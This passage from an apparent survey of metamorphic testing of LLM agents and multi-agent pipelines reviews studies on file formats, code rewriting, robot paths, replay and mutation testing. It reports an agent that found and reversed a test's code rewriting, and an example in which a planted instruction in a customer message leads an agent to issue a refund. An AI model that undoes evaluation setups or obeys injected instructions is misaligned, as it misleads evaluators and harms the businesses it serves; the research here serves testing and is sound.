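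With Gemini, the success rate fell from 96.9% on the original tasks to 88.1% on the heavier rewording. The study's design implies that these rates represent 155 and 141 of 160 runs. Those runs cover only 20 tasks, with eight runs each, so two tasks that failed every time would be enough to explain the drop. The heavier version also combines many changes, so the result doesn't show which relation the agents violated. The breakdown by domain also contains an error, since it gives success rates of 87.5%, which is impossible with the 30 runs per domain that the design implies.

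ReliabilityBench checks each run against a stated goal, such as a confirmed seat for Bob on the cheapest flight to Paris, so the study had ground truth for every task. Gupta reports only success rates, not how often paired runs ended differently.

The tool failures suggest another relation that needs no stated goal, namely that a temporary timeout should not change the end state. In a separate experiment, the agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when tools sometimes timed out, and in 75 of 80 when tools sometimes refused calls because the agent had made too many. This four-run difference is weak evidence that refused calls are harder to handle.

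The tests by de Zarzà and colleagues with 19 science problems also relied on reference answers. They measured the cosine similarity between each model's solution and a reference solution, and called a response stable if rewording the problem changed this score by less than 0.05. The table shows six of the seven models:

| Model | Average score | Stable responses | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
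| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% | 0.143 |

Qwen3-30B was the most stable model but scored well below Hermes-4-70B, which was among the least stable, so a tester could not have used stability to find the model closest to the reference answers. The paper concludes that larger models are more fragile, but the figures clearly support this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable than the smaller one on both measures, and the larger Hermes model was more stable on one measure and less stable on the other.

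The scores are rough because cosine similarity can overlook a single wrong digit. The researchers ran each version of a problem only once, at a temperature that allows considerable randomness, and limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions. The models had no tools, so the experiment tested how they reason but not how they act.

The percentages of stable responses are consistent with 152 comparisons per model, which is 19 problems times all eight transformations. They therefore seem to include the transformation that leaves the problem unchanged, which makes a model look more stable. They also seem to include the transformation that adds a contrast with another scenario, which can change the right answer and so makes a model look less stable.

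Even careful rewording often changes the task by accident. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), 240 paraphrases of robot instructions passed a language model's check and a similarity threshold. One of the researchers then reviewed them by hand and judged that 78 (32%) described a different task. Excluding these hardly changed the averages, which all stayed within their original 95% confidence intervals. But a tester investigating violations one by one would have had many false alarms.

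The filter can also change a study's conclusions. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with simulated tools. A rule that only checks the format of edited fields lets a tester change a Slack channel's identifier, which changes the task. A stricter rule, which accepts an altered task only if replaying a saved solution still works, wrongly rejected 32 of 96 altered tasks that an agent could still have completed in another permitted way.

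*ToolRobustBench* (2026) rewords the tools instead of the request, for instance by giving a tool an alias or rewriting its description. It compares the agent's choice with a "gold tool" listed for each task, so it needs a reference answer too.

### Converting the documents to another format

In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing a deployed pipeline without labels. They uploaded the same content in four file formats to document services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba and compared the results. These services do more than pass text to a model. For example, OpenAI's opens files with a code interpreter, while Google's and Anthropic's split files into pieces and insert these into the model's input.

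The four formats were plain text (TXT), Markdown (MD), JSON and CSV. Markdown is text with simple formatting marks, JSON attaches a name to every value, and CSV stores a table with commas between the cells. In one case, OpenAI's service had to decide which of two patients should get care first. Given the TXT file, it noted a leg fracture, found no sign that either patient's case was more urgent, and gave them equal priority. Given the same records as CSV, it looked at the patients' jobs instead and chose patient A.

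The study used three relations:

1. **Decision.** The final decision must be the same in all formats.
2. **Evidence.** The facts that the service cites for its decision must be similar in all formats.
3. **Stability.** If three repeated runs agree with each other in one format, they must also agree in the others. If they disagree in one format, they must disagree in the others.

None of these requires a known correct answer. The decisions are easy to compare because they are short, such as "yes" or "no". For the evidence relation, the service lists up to ten facts, and a program sorts them into categories such as age or symptom. The similarity between two runs is the number of categories they share divided by the number of categories cited in either run. If one run cites age and symptom and another cites age, gender and job, they share one of four categories, so the similarity is 0.25. This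 is below the threshold of 0.3, so the relation is violated.

The researchers took 250 cases from each of four datasets. MedQA contains questions from US medical licensing exams, and Construct contains patient records that the researchers assembled from public data. DiscrimEval contains decisions about people, designed to reveal discrimination, and Credit Card contains clients of a Taiwanese bank who may or may not default. With four services, four formats and three repetitions, this made 48,000 runs. The table shows how often the decision relation failed, meaning that at least one format led to a different decision:

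| Dataset | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Alibaba | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.9% | 76.4% | 17.4% | 42.0% | 50.4% |
| Construct | 29.5% | 44.5% | 21.5% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| DiscrimEval | 17.1% | 8.8% | 12.3% | 21.7% | 15.0% |
| Credit Card | 52.9% | 25.5% | 91.6% | 77.1% | 61.8% |

The overall average failure rate was 41.3%. The evidence relation failed in 25.1% of cases and the stability relation in 45.3%. In 36% of the evidence violations, the decision stayed the same, so a tester who compared only decisions would have missed them.

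The services used GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long. Newer models now outperform these, and the providers may have changed how they process files. The figures are therefore more useful as evidence that the test works than as a ranking of providers.

#### How much of this was chance?

Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but the services' outputs still varied between identical runs, and the violation rates include this variation. Comparing four formats at once makes the problem worse. Suppose the format has no effect, and a service gives its usual answer in 90% of runs and one other answer in 10%. Four runs, one per format, would all agree with a probability of 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ ≈ 66%, so the decision relation would fail 34% of the time.

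The stability relation is even more sensitive. Three runs of this service have a 73% chance of agreeing (0.9³ + 0.1³). The chance that the four formats are all stable or all unstable is 29% (0.73⁴ + 0.27⁴), so the relation would fail 71% of the time. Yet a service whose three runs never all agree would satisfy the relation perfectly. The 45.3% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how stable each format is.

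The study contains better evidence that the format mattered. Markdown and plain text are very similar, so comparing them works as an informal control. The table shows how often the decision differed from the one for plain text:

| Service | MedQA, MD | MedQA, CSV | Construct, MD | Construct, CSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9% | 65.7% | 2.1% | 29.8% |
| Anthropic | 4.5% | 74.3% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
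| Google | 2.4% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Alibaba | 6.7% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 56.0% |

OpenAI's service gave different MedQA answers for Markdown than for plain text only 1.9% of the time, far less often than if its answers had mainly been varying by chance. For Anthropic's service on Construct, Markdown caused as many changes as CSV, so the Markdown control can't rule out chance variation there.

Some formats also made the answers more random. On Construct, OpenAI's service made the same decision all three times in more than 95% of cases in TXT, MD and JSON, but in only 14% of cases in CSV. This increase in randomness is also a real effect of the format, even though the individual CSV answers vary by chance.

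The researchers also took the majority decision of three runs in each format, on MedQA and Construct. This would cut violations from 34% to 11% in the invented 90/10 example, but in the study it cut them only from about 44% to 37%, which suggests that most of the disagreement on these two datasets was systematic.

#### Which format was better?

MedQA and Construct have labels, so Zhang and colleagues could check which decisions were right. On Construct, the average accuracy was 93% with TXT and 68% with CSV. With CSV, the accuracy of Alibaba's service fell by 56 percentage points, the largest drop in the study, though the abstract gives 53.63. On MedQA, however, CSV slightly improved the service's accuracy, while JSON lowered it by almost 17 points.

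Accuracy alone would have hidden many of the changes, because gains on some questions mostly cancelled out losses on others. Anthropic's service answered 55.4% of the MedQA questions correctly in MD and 57.2% in JSON, but its answers differed between the two formats on 16.1% of the questions.

The most effective remedy was to convert every document to the format that had worked best for the service and task. This removed nearly all violations of the decision relation, a reduction of 44 percentage points on average. A large reduction is expected because all four versions then reach the service in the same format. The gain in accuracy is more informative. On Construct, OpenAI's service improved from 69.9% with CSV to 98.7% after conversion to MD. A company could do the same with its suppliers' offers, but it would need some labelled cases to find the best format. If it picked the wrong one,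 the pipeline could pass every format test and still make the same mistakes each time.

#### What a tester can learn from it

The transformation is probably sound, because the researchers generated all four files from one record and two experts found no differences in meaning within any of 20 sets. A sample that small can't rule out occasional errors, though. The evidence comparator has weaker support. The experts tested its threshold on only 20 samples, and the facts a service cites may not be the ones that determined its decision.

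The study also excluded Excel files because Google's service couldn't read them, though that inability would have been a clear failure to treat formats alike. It didn't test PDFs, which suppliers often send.

The study also did not show which stage caused the errors. The provider's software may have lost or rearranged part of the table, or the model may have misread it. Zhang and colleagues suggest building pipelines from separate modules to find out. The company with the chair purchase has an advantage here because it can inspect the reader agent's table for each format. Its pipeline also looks up delivery records and changes a request's status. The services in the study only returned a decision, so nobody has yet shown how often a format change leads to a wrong end state.

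### Rewriting the code around a bug

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) handled random variation better in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*. They gave agents real bug reports from open-source Python projects after rewriting parts of each project so that the code looked different but did the same thing. An agent should fix the bug equally often in the original and rewritten code.

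They used 14 transformations. Some resemble changes programmers make themselves, such as renaming a variable or swapping the two branches of an "if" statement. Others are deliberately awkward, such as splitting a string into pieces or adding code that never runs. Two add decoys to the code. For example, if the bug report mentions a method, the tool may add an unused method with the same name elsewhere, so that an agent searching for the name also finds the wrong place.

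Such changes are riskier in a whole project than in a single function. Rewriting *a* + *b* as *b* + *a* is harmless for numbers but changes the result if *a* and *b* are pieces of text. Even an unused method can matter, because some programs inspect their own code. The researchers therefore applied each transformation at every suitable place in three projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same result as before. They also ran each task's own tests on every rewritten version before giving it to an agent. This is far more thorough than checking a few samples by hand, but it can't detect changes in behaviour that the tests don't cover.

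The experiment covered 54 tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, were each run in two harnesses, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode, making eight agents. Each agent attempted every task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 runs. The runs on the original code served as the control.

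The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by at most 6.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 6 of the 16, whereas about one such interval would be expected by chance. The effect therefore seems real but small. The largest drop was for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it.

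No model was reliably the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent but 5.2 in OpenCode, so a company can't rely on a robustness score measured in a different harness from its own.

Even 20 runs per side were too few for single tasks, because only differences of about 25 points or more could be significant. Of the 432 comparisons, 14 were significant, which is no more than chance could produce. This agrees with the earlier calculations of how many runs a tester needs.

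The rewriting had a clearer effect on cost. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs became more expensive in all eight combinations, by up to 23%. A tester who compares only the final results would miss this increase.

The researchers also read 20 traces to find out what went wrong. In one, Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the bug report and was misled by decoys that contained it. In another, Kimi K2.5 saw a test fail, wrongly blamed a text that the transformation had split, and submitted its faulty repair.

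Some agents noticed that someone had tampered with the code. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 found the rewriting in the project's change history and reversed it before fixing the bug. This happened so often in early trials that the researchers limited how many files could contain decoys. An agent that restores the original code is no longer working on the follow-up input, so a tester should hide the transformation from the change history or exclude such runs.

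The study used the benchmarks' own tests to judge whether a repair worked, so it needed a reference for every task. Without those tests, a tester could run both repaired versions on the same inputs and compare their behavior. The tester would then have to examine any difference, because a vague bug report may allow more than one valid repair.

### Changing a robot's surroundings

An embodied agent controls a body, such as a robot arm or a drone, often in a simulator. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tested models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The usual test checks whether the robot ends up holding the apple, for instance. It can miss collisions, dropped objects and needless detours on the way. The researchers compared the robot's paths instead:

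| Change | Expected effect on the path |
|---|---|
| Replace "pick the apple" with "grab the apple" | About the same |
| Add an object far from the apple | About the same |
| Make the scene slightly brighter or darker | About the same |
| Say "don't pick the apple" | Clearly different |
| Move the apple | Different, roughly in proportion to the move |

They measured the difference with the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

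The experiment used five models, two simulated robots, four tasks and 9,320 pairs of runs. It found several kinds of failure, including some in runs that completed the task. Valle and colleagues still recommend checking task success, because the results depend on how large a difference the tester tolerates. The relation for "don't pick the apple" is also too weak, since it only requires a different path, and a robot that picks the apple by another route satisfies it.

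Other relations can reveal wasted effort even when nobody knows the best route. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated household agent that took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when given an intermediate goal. Adding a stop can't shorten the best route, so the original route was not the best one.

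They used four relations of this kind. A detour, an unnecessary action, a stricter goal or a cosmetic change to the room should never reduce the number of steps. The four planners violated these relations in 31.9% of tests on average. The relation for cosmetic changes misses some inefficient routes because it reports only a shorter route after the change. If new furniture materials leave the best route unchanged, a longer route also shows inefficiency.

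A violation proves that a better route existed, but the agent may not have had enough information to find it. An agent that enters an unfamiliar home has to explore, and a detour may lead it past the right door by chance. Repeating the original instruction would show how much the number of steps varies when the instruction stays the same.

#### Questions about recorded surroundings

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSpace*, tested whether models understand the space around them. They didn't change the surroundings or let the models act. They took images from 158 recorded runs of household robots, robot arms and drones, asked six models related questions about them, and checked whether the answers fitted together. Their six relations come from logic and geometry:

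- **Transitivity.** If B is east of A and C is north of B, then C is northeast of A.
- **Symmetry.** If B is east of A, then A is west of B, and the distance is the same both ways.
- **No contradiction.** B can't be both east and west of A.
- **Triangle inequality.** The direct distance from A to C can't exceed the distance by way of B.
- **Size and depth.** If a cup looks twice as tall in one image as in another, it should be half as far away.
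- **Relative size.** If a table is three times as tall as a cup in one image, it should be three times as tall in the next, after allowing for distance.

A program checked the answers against these rules. Each of the six models got 30,300 test cases, and together they made 90,422 errors, a rate of about 50%. The best model, GPT-5, had an average score of 0.52, where 1 means no violations. Five people who answered a tenth of the questions scored 0.96. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

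Xu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the reported errors by hand and found nine false alarms, all from the two relations that compare sizes. These relations need a tolerance, which the researchers based on how precisely people estimate. The transitivity relation also depends on what direction words mean. If C is ten metres east and one metre north of A, many people would say C is east of A, not northeast.

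The study is unusual because it also measured how many errors the relations missed. The researchers ran MetaSpace and five benchmarks on the same new recordings, and human reviewers identified 1,080 errors that could affect a robot's work. MetaSpace found 988 (91.5%). In the other 8.5%, the answers were consistent but wrong. For example, a model said that A was left of B and B was right of A, when A was actually right of B. The real share of missed errors may be higher, since the count excludes errors that none of the methods found.

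The check for random variation was less convincing. The researchers asked GPT-4o the same 720 questions in five rounds and found no significant difference between rounds. But their test compared the rounds as a whole, so changes could cancel out if some answers got worse and others got better.

They also found that GPT-4o's score for judging directions from a new viewpoint rose from 0.11 to 0.45 when the model drew a map of the objects on a grid before answering. This may overstate the improvement, because answers that come from one map will usually agree with each other even if the map is wrong.

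### Which studies needed a reference answer?

The table separates the comparison in each main experiment from any labels that the researchers used afterwards to check their results.

| Study | What changed | What the researchers compared | Reference answer needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Wording of the request | Whether each run reached its goal | Yes, a goal for every task |
| de Zarzà and colleagues | Wording of a science problem | Similarity to a reference solution | Yes |
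| *ToolRobustBench* | Names and descriptions of tools | Chosen tool and listed tool | Yes |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Code around a bug | Share of repairs that passed the tests | Yes, tests for every task |
| Zhang and colleagues | File format | Decisions, cited facts and stability | No, only to measure accuracy |
| Valle and colleagues | Instruction, objects and lighting | Paths of the robot | No |
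| Wu and colleagues | Route, actions, goal and appearance of the room | Number of steps | No best route, but a check that the agent reached its goal |
| Xu and colleagues | Questions about recorded images | Answers to related questions | No, only to count missed errors |

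## What changes when several agents work in sequence or together?

In a pipeline of several agents, a difference can start at one stage and then grow, shrink or vanish before it reaches the end. A tester who looks only at the final result can't tell where the difference began and may not notice it at all.

### How a difference travels through the stages

Suppose the tester reverses the order of the six chair offers. Whenever one of the three agents gets equivalent inputs in both runs, its outputs are also equivalent in 95% of pairs. If no later agent repairs a difference, the whole pipeline gives equivalent results in

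0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

of pairs. The tester therefore sees violations in 14% of pairs, although each agent looks fairly reliable on its own. With ten such stages, only 60% of pairs would still match. To reach 95% overall, each of the three agents would have to preserve equivalence 98.3% of the time.

Later stages can also hide a difference. Suppose the reader agent's tables differ in 20% of pairs, half of these differences don't affect the recommendation, and the other agents add none of their own. The final results then differ in only 10% of pairs. For example, the reader agent may get the warranty wrong for an offer that is far too expensive to win. That mistake is harmless here but could affect the leading offer in the next purchase.

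In general, let *d* be the share of pairs in which the first stage diverges, *h* the share of these differences that later stages hide, and *n* the share of the remaining pairs in which a later stage diverges by itself. The final results differ in

*d*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *d*)*n*

of pairs. With *d* = 20%, *h* = 50% and *n* = 0, this is 10%. But it is also 10% if the reader never diverges and the analyst does so in one pair out of ten. The company would have to fix a different agent in each case, and the final results don't show which. Checking the tables directly also takes fewer runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference, the tester needs 14 pairs if differences occur in 20% of them, but 29 pairs if they occur in 10%.

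Checking only the intermediate outputs isn't enough either. A table comparator may flag differences that don't matter, such as column order, and miss a footnote that later determines the purchase. The tester should therefore check relations at each stage and at the end.

Masking is common in practice. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared 614 pairs of runs on 32 tasks with attached files. In one run of each pair, they damaged the data that the agents had extracted, for instance by swapping table columns or blurring an image. They then compared the steps, meaning which agents and tools the system used and whether the calls succeeded, as well as the outcomes:

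| | Same outcome | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same steps | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different steps | 40.3% | 39.9% |

The steps differed in about 80% of pairs, and in half of those the outcome was still the same. Repeated runs on undamaged data usually took the same steps, so chance probably explains only a small part of the difference. In one task, symbols inserted into number cells lengthened the run from three steps to nine, but the answer didn't change.

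The opposite problem occurred in the 15.3%. A watermark on an image left the sequence of agents and tools unchanged, but the final list of fractions was missing some entries. Comparing only the steps can't detect this, because it ignores what the agents wrote to each other. For the chair purchase, the tester has to compare the values in the tables. The study's percentages don't apply to metamorphic tests, because damaging the data can change the right answer.

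Errors can also become harder to recognise as they pass from one agent to the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the first agent invents a cost figure of $71.2 billion, when the true value is $63.1 billion. The second agent calculates a growth rate from it, the third explains the growth, and the fourth, which has no source documents, approves the text. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of invented facts at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth.

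### A relation for a single tool call

Some relations can check one stage while the pipeline is running. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied web services that ignore part of a query but still return a normal-looking answer. Their main relation compares counts. For example, the number of Polish suppliers that deliver within two weeks plus the number that don't must equal the total number of Polish suppliers. If the service ignores the delivery filter, all three counts are the same and the sum is wrong. The harness can check this with two extra queries.

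Eleven of 15 public research services silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake, such as a misnamed filter, and some counts were up to 691 times too large. An invariance test of the whole pipeline could easily miss a misnamed filter, because the service would ignore it in both runs.

Detecting the problem wasn't enough to prevent wrong answers. In a benchmark with seeded faults, seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. Warning the agents that the count had failed the check reduced this only to 70.1%. When the harness withheld the number instead, the share fell to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then said they couldn't determine the count.

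### Finding the stage at fault

When the final results violate a relation, the tester can usually find the responsible stage in four steps:

1. Record the input and output of every stage in both runs.
2. Go through the stages in order and find the earliest one that turned equivalent inputs into outputs that are not equivalent.
3. Run the later stages several times from the source run's intermediate result, and several times from the follow-up run's.
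4. Check whether the final result depends on which intermediate result the later stages received.

Suppose reversing the offers often changes the recommendation from Alder to Birch, and the reader's two tables disagree about one delivery time. The analyst can also open the original offers, so their order might affect it directly. The tester therefore combines each table with each order and runs the analyst and the writer 20 times per combination. These invented numbers show how often they recommend Alder:

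| | Offers in original order | Offers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Table from the source run | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Table from the follow-up run | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The table makes a large difference and the order seen by the analyst makes almost none, so the cause is the reader's output. This doesn't show which table is right, but a person can now find out by looking up one delivery time in one offer instead of working through the whole purchase.

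Some research on locating failures assumes that somebody knows what the agent should have done. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest step where replacing the agent's action with the ideal one turns failure into success. A tester without an oracle doesn't know the ideal action, so they have to use the result from the other run instead.

#### Replays need a control

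The later agents may behave differently in a replay just by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this by restoring the state before a step and letting the agent continue several times from a changed action and, as a placebo, several times from the original one. The table cells in which the tester replays an unchanged run serve the same purpose.

Shah (2026) describes a related problem in *Causal Agent Replay*. His tool keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the model redo one decision, and runs the agent forward from there many times. Because this also redoes every later decision, an early step that had nothing to do with the failure can seem to matter. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step where redoing the decision still clearly changes the outcome.

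In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The error comes from the decision, and the refund call only carries it out. He validated the method on small artificial models whose causes he had chosen, so it is unclear how well it works on real pipelines.

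Sometimes no single step is responsible for a failure. If the reader misreads a price and the analyst also uses the wrong formula, correcting either mistake alone may still leave the wrong supplier ranked first. If the reader instead drops the word "draft" and the analyst skips the lookup that would have revealed it, correcting either mistake is enough. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) looks for sets of repairs because a ranking of single steps can't distinguish these two cases.

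#### Inherited and new differences

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, separate what an agent inherits from what it adds. They run the same task with and without an injected error, and a language model scores how much each agent's input and output change. From such pairs they estimate how strongly each agent usually passes on a decline in quality. An agent's own share of the problem is then

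own decline = max(0, total decline − Σ weight × decline of each earlier agent)

Suppose the reader agent's output gets worse by 0.4, the analyst agent's output gets worse by 0.5, and the analyst usually passes on 80% of the reader's decline. The reader then accounts for 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 of the analyst's decline, and the analyst's own share is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. The reader has the larger share, although the analyst's output declined more.

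The researchers tested their method on six kinds of workflow, including sequences, debates and votes, with three Qwen models. Its predictions of how strongly errors would affect the final output had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler regression. Giving retrieved documents to the agent the method selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. But the comparison was with no retrieval, so this figure doesn't show how much choosing the right agent contributed.

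#### What a replay has to restore

A replay is useful only if it starts from the same state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They re-ran the recorded code without calling a model, so the model's randomness played no role. With the documented settings, the printed output, database changes and verdict all matched in only 42 cases. When they also reset the random number generator before every interaction, all three matched in 68.

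Most of the gap came from messages about when a login expires, which had no effect on the database. When the researchers ignored the printed output, 66 and 70 cases matched. But two replays can also look identical and differ in ways that matter later. In one case, the outputs and all database rows matched but the login tokens differed, so the same follow-up program could add a song playlist in one replay and got an "unauthorised" error in the other.

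For the chair purchase, the tester should restore the database, the clock, the login sessions and the agents' memories along with the reader's table. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* recommends mocks, which can replace the reader and return the recorded table while the analyst and writer use the real model. The writer must work on a copy of the purchasing system. Shah's method excludes tools with real side effects.

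### Relations on the team itself

The tester can also change the team of agents while keeping the request and documents fixed. Whether the outcome should stay the same depends on why the company arranged the agents as it did.

| Change | Same outcome is a fair requirement if | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Rename an agent | Instructions and handoffs use the new name | The name tells others what the agent can do |
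| Change the speaking order | The agents have equal roles and the same information | An agent needs an earlier agent's result |
| Replace an agent by an equivalent one | Both do the same job equally well at that stage | The old agent remembers past purchases |
| Split one role in two | The two agents together have the same information, tools and permissions | The company wants to separate duties |

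Renaming the analyst "Agent B" should be harmless in a fixed sequence. But if a coordinating agent decides who works next, it may rely mainly on the name. "Senior analyst" isn't a neutral name either, because other agents may reasonably give that agent's opinion more weight.

The speaking order can't change in the chair pipeline, because the analyst needs the reader's table. It could change if the company had three agents discuss the offers and vote. If the rules require one of them to speak last, that agent must stay last.

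An agent is equivalent to another if it is a fresh copy of the same model with the same instructions, and swapping in such a copy is another way to measure the baseline disagreement rate. A different model is equivalent only if it produces equivalent outputs at that stage, so the tester should compare the two readers' tables before comparing the final memos.

Splitting the analyst into one agent that looks up delivery records and another that scores the offers should not change the winner. If it does, the lookup agent's summary may omit something the scoring agent needs. That would be a fault in the handoff, even if both agents followed their instructions.

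#### What researchers have measured

Speaking order is the best studied of these changes. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three agents debate 798 multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then vote. Two agents used a weaker model and the third used a stronger one. The researchers ran every debate twice, with the stronger agent speaking first and then with it speaking last, for ten pairs of models.

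| | Stronger agent first | Stronger agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent's view prevailed | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Correct final answers | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The first row covers only questions on which the two models disagreed when asked separately and the debate adopted one of their answers. A tester could measure it without labels. These questions made up about 45% of the total, so a shift of 21 points among them suggests that the order changed the final answer on at least 9% of all questions. Accuracy moved by only about 2 points, so most of these changes are not visible in it.

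The differences between the two orders were statistically significant, but the models are no longer current, and the agents had no tools. If one agent is known to be better, letting it speak first may be a better remedy for a violation than having the company make the debate insensitive to order.

The effect of speaking order can also disappear before the final output. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six orders of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. In the early rounds, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were about the same whatever the order, so a test of the final statements alone would have missed the effect.

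Apparently nobody has published measurements of how often teams violate the other three relations, although Bhardwaj proposes one of them, replacing an agent with an equivalent one.

### Seeding faults between agents

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, seeded faults in ten workflows with 49 agents and 47 tools. They defined 14 kinds of fault in four groups:

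- **Handoffs:** remove one, reverse it, send it to the wrong agent or add a needless one.
- **Tools:** remove one, swap it for another, rename it or make it return errors.
- **Restrictions:** remove a ban on a tool, turn it into a permission, or ban a tool the agent needs.
- **Agents:** remove one, swap two agents' instructions or delete an agent's instructions.

They created 1,084 altered workflows with one fault each. With three repetitions per test, this took 29,601 runs, all using GPT-4.1-mini. They compared each altered workflow with the original to see whether the agents used different tools or handoffs, whether the outcome or order of steps changed, and whether an agent succeeded in making a call that the original prohibited.

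| Test suite | Tools and handoffs | Outcome and steps | Forbidden calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of agents near the start | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| One or two tests per agent | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random tenth of all tests | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| All tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full suite scores 100% by construction, because the percentages count only faults that at least one of its tests could detect. For example, the first column excludes 101 of the 1,084 altered workflows because they caused no detectable change in tools or handoffs. The researchers created the three smaller suites to imitate common practice, rather than using tests that developers had written.

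The smaller suites detected removed restrictions least often, at only 19% to 28% by outcome and steps. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain that the agent gains a capability it seldom uses, but this contradicts their definition, under which removing the restriction doesn't yet make the tool available. More likely, the removal mainly changes what happens when an agent attempts the call, and few tests provoke an attempt. The smaller suites detected 49% to 62% of the more dangerous faults, which turn the ban into a permission so that the call succeeds.

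#### Measuring a set of relations

The experiment compared every faulty workflow with a trusted original. A metamorphic test has no such original and runs the source and follow-up inputs on the same system. To measure which faults a set of relations catches, the tester therefore runs both inputs on each faulty copy and on the unaltered pipeline. A fault counts as caught only if the copy violates at least one relation clearly more often than the unaltered pipeline.

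Invariance relations alone may miss a removed restriction because it is missing from both runs. If the writer agent may now approve purchases by itself, it may do so with the offers in either order, and the two end states will match. If it never tries, they will match as well. Other faults in the chair pipeline need other relations:

| Seeded fault | Test that can catch it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
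| Reader skips the last offer | Reverse the offers and compare the tables | A different offer goes missing |
| Analyst picks the first name in the alphabet | Exchange the names of the winner and another supplier | The recommended name fails to change |
| Harness no longer enforces permissions | Remove the writer's right to change the status | The status changes anyway |
| Analyst never hands over to the writer | Check that a memo exists | Both runs lack one, so they match |

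An ordinary check of a single run will find the last fault, so it needs no metamorphic relation. For the permission test, the request must give the agent a reason to attempt the forbidden action. The tester could send "The approver is away, so please approve this yourself" from two accounts, only one of which has the right to approve. The request from the account without that right must fail, even if the other goes through. If the restriction is missing, both will go through.

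Seeded faults can also expose a weak comparator. One operator in the experiment gives a tool a similar name, and all 45 of these changes counted as detectable. The comparison matches tools by name, so it probably reported a difference even when the agent used the renamed tool as before. A tester who renames agents or tools has to change the new names back to the originals in the traces before comparing them.

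### Testing the comparison of plans

Some agents write a plan that other software then carries out. In *WorkflowPerturb*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether common similarity measures detect known damage to such plans. Their work grew out of a Microsoft system that turns troubleshooting guides into automated workflows. In that system, every update to a model or prompt could change a workflow that engineers had already approved.

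They took 4,973 workflows and had language models remove, merge or reword 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps. This gave 44,757 variants, which they scored with seven measures. One measure, which compares the steps and the connections between them, fell roughly in line with the share of steps removed. BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, fell from 0.81 to 0.68 when that share rose from 10% to 30%, but rose to 0.72 at 50%. It compares only as many steps as the shorter workflow contains, so removing more steps left fewer, earlier ones to compare.

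The researchers recommend a measure and an alarm threshold for each kind of damage. But the check for missing steps failed to flag 41.6% of the plans that had lost 30% of their steps, and harmless rewording set off false alarms in up to 21.5% of cases. They based the thresholds on average scores, and many individual plans score above or below the average. A company can adjust the thresholds by damaging its own approved plans in the same way.

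These results are for written plans that nobody executed. A plan can still work without a trivial step, but omitting a single safety check can cause an outage. The study also didn't cover steps in the wrong order or calls to the wrong tool, and half of the original workflows had six steps or fewer.

### Recording runs and disturbing messages

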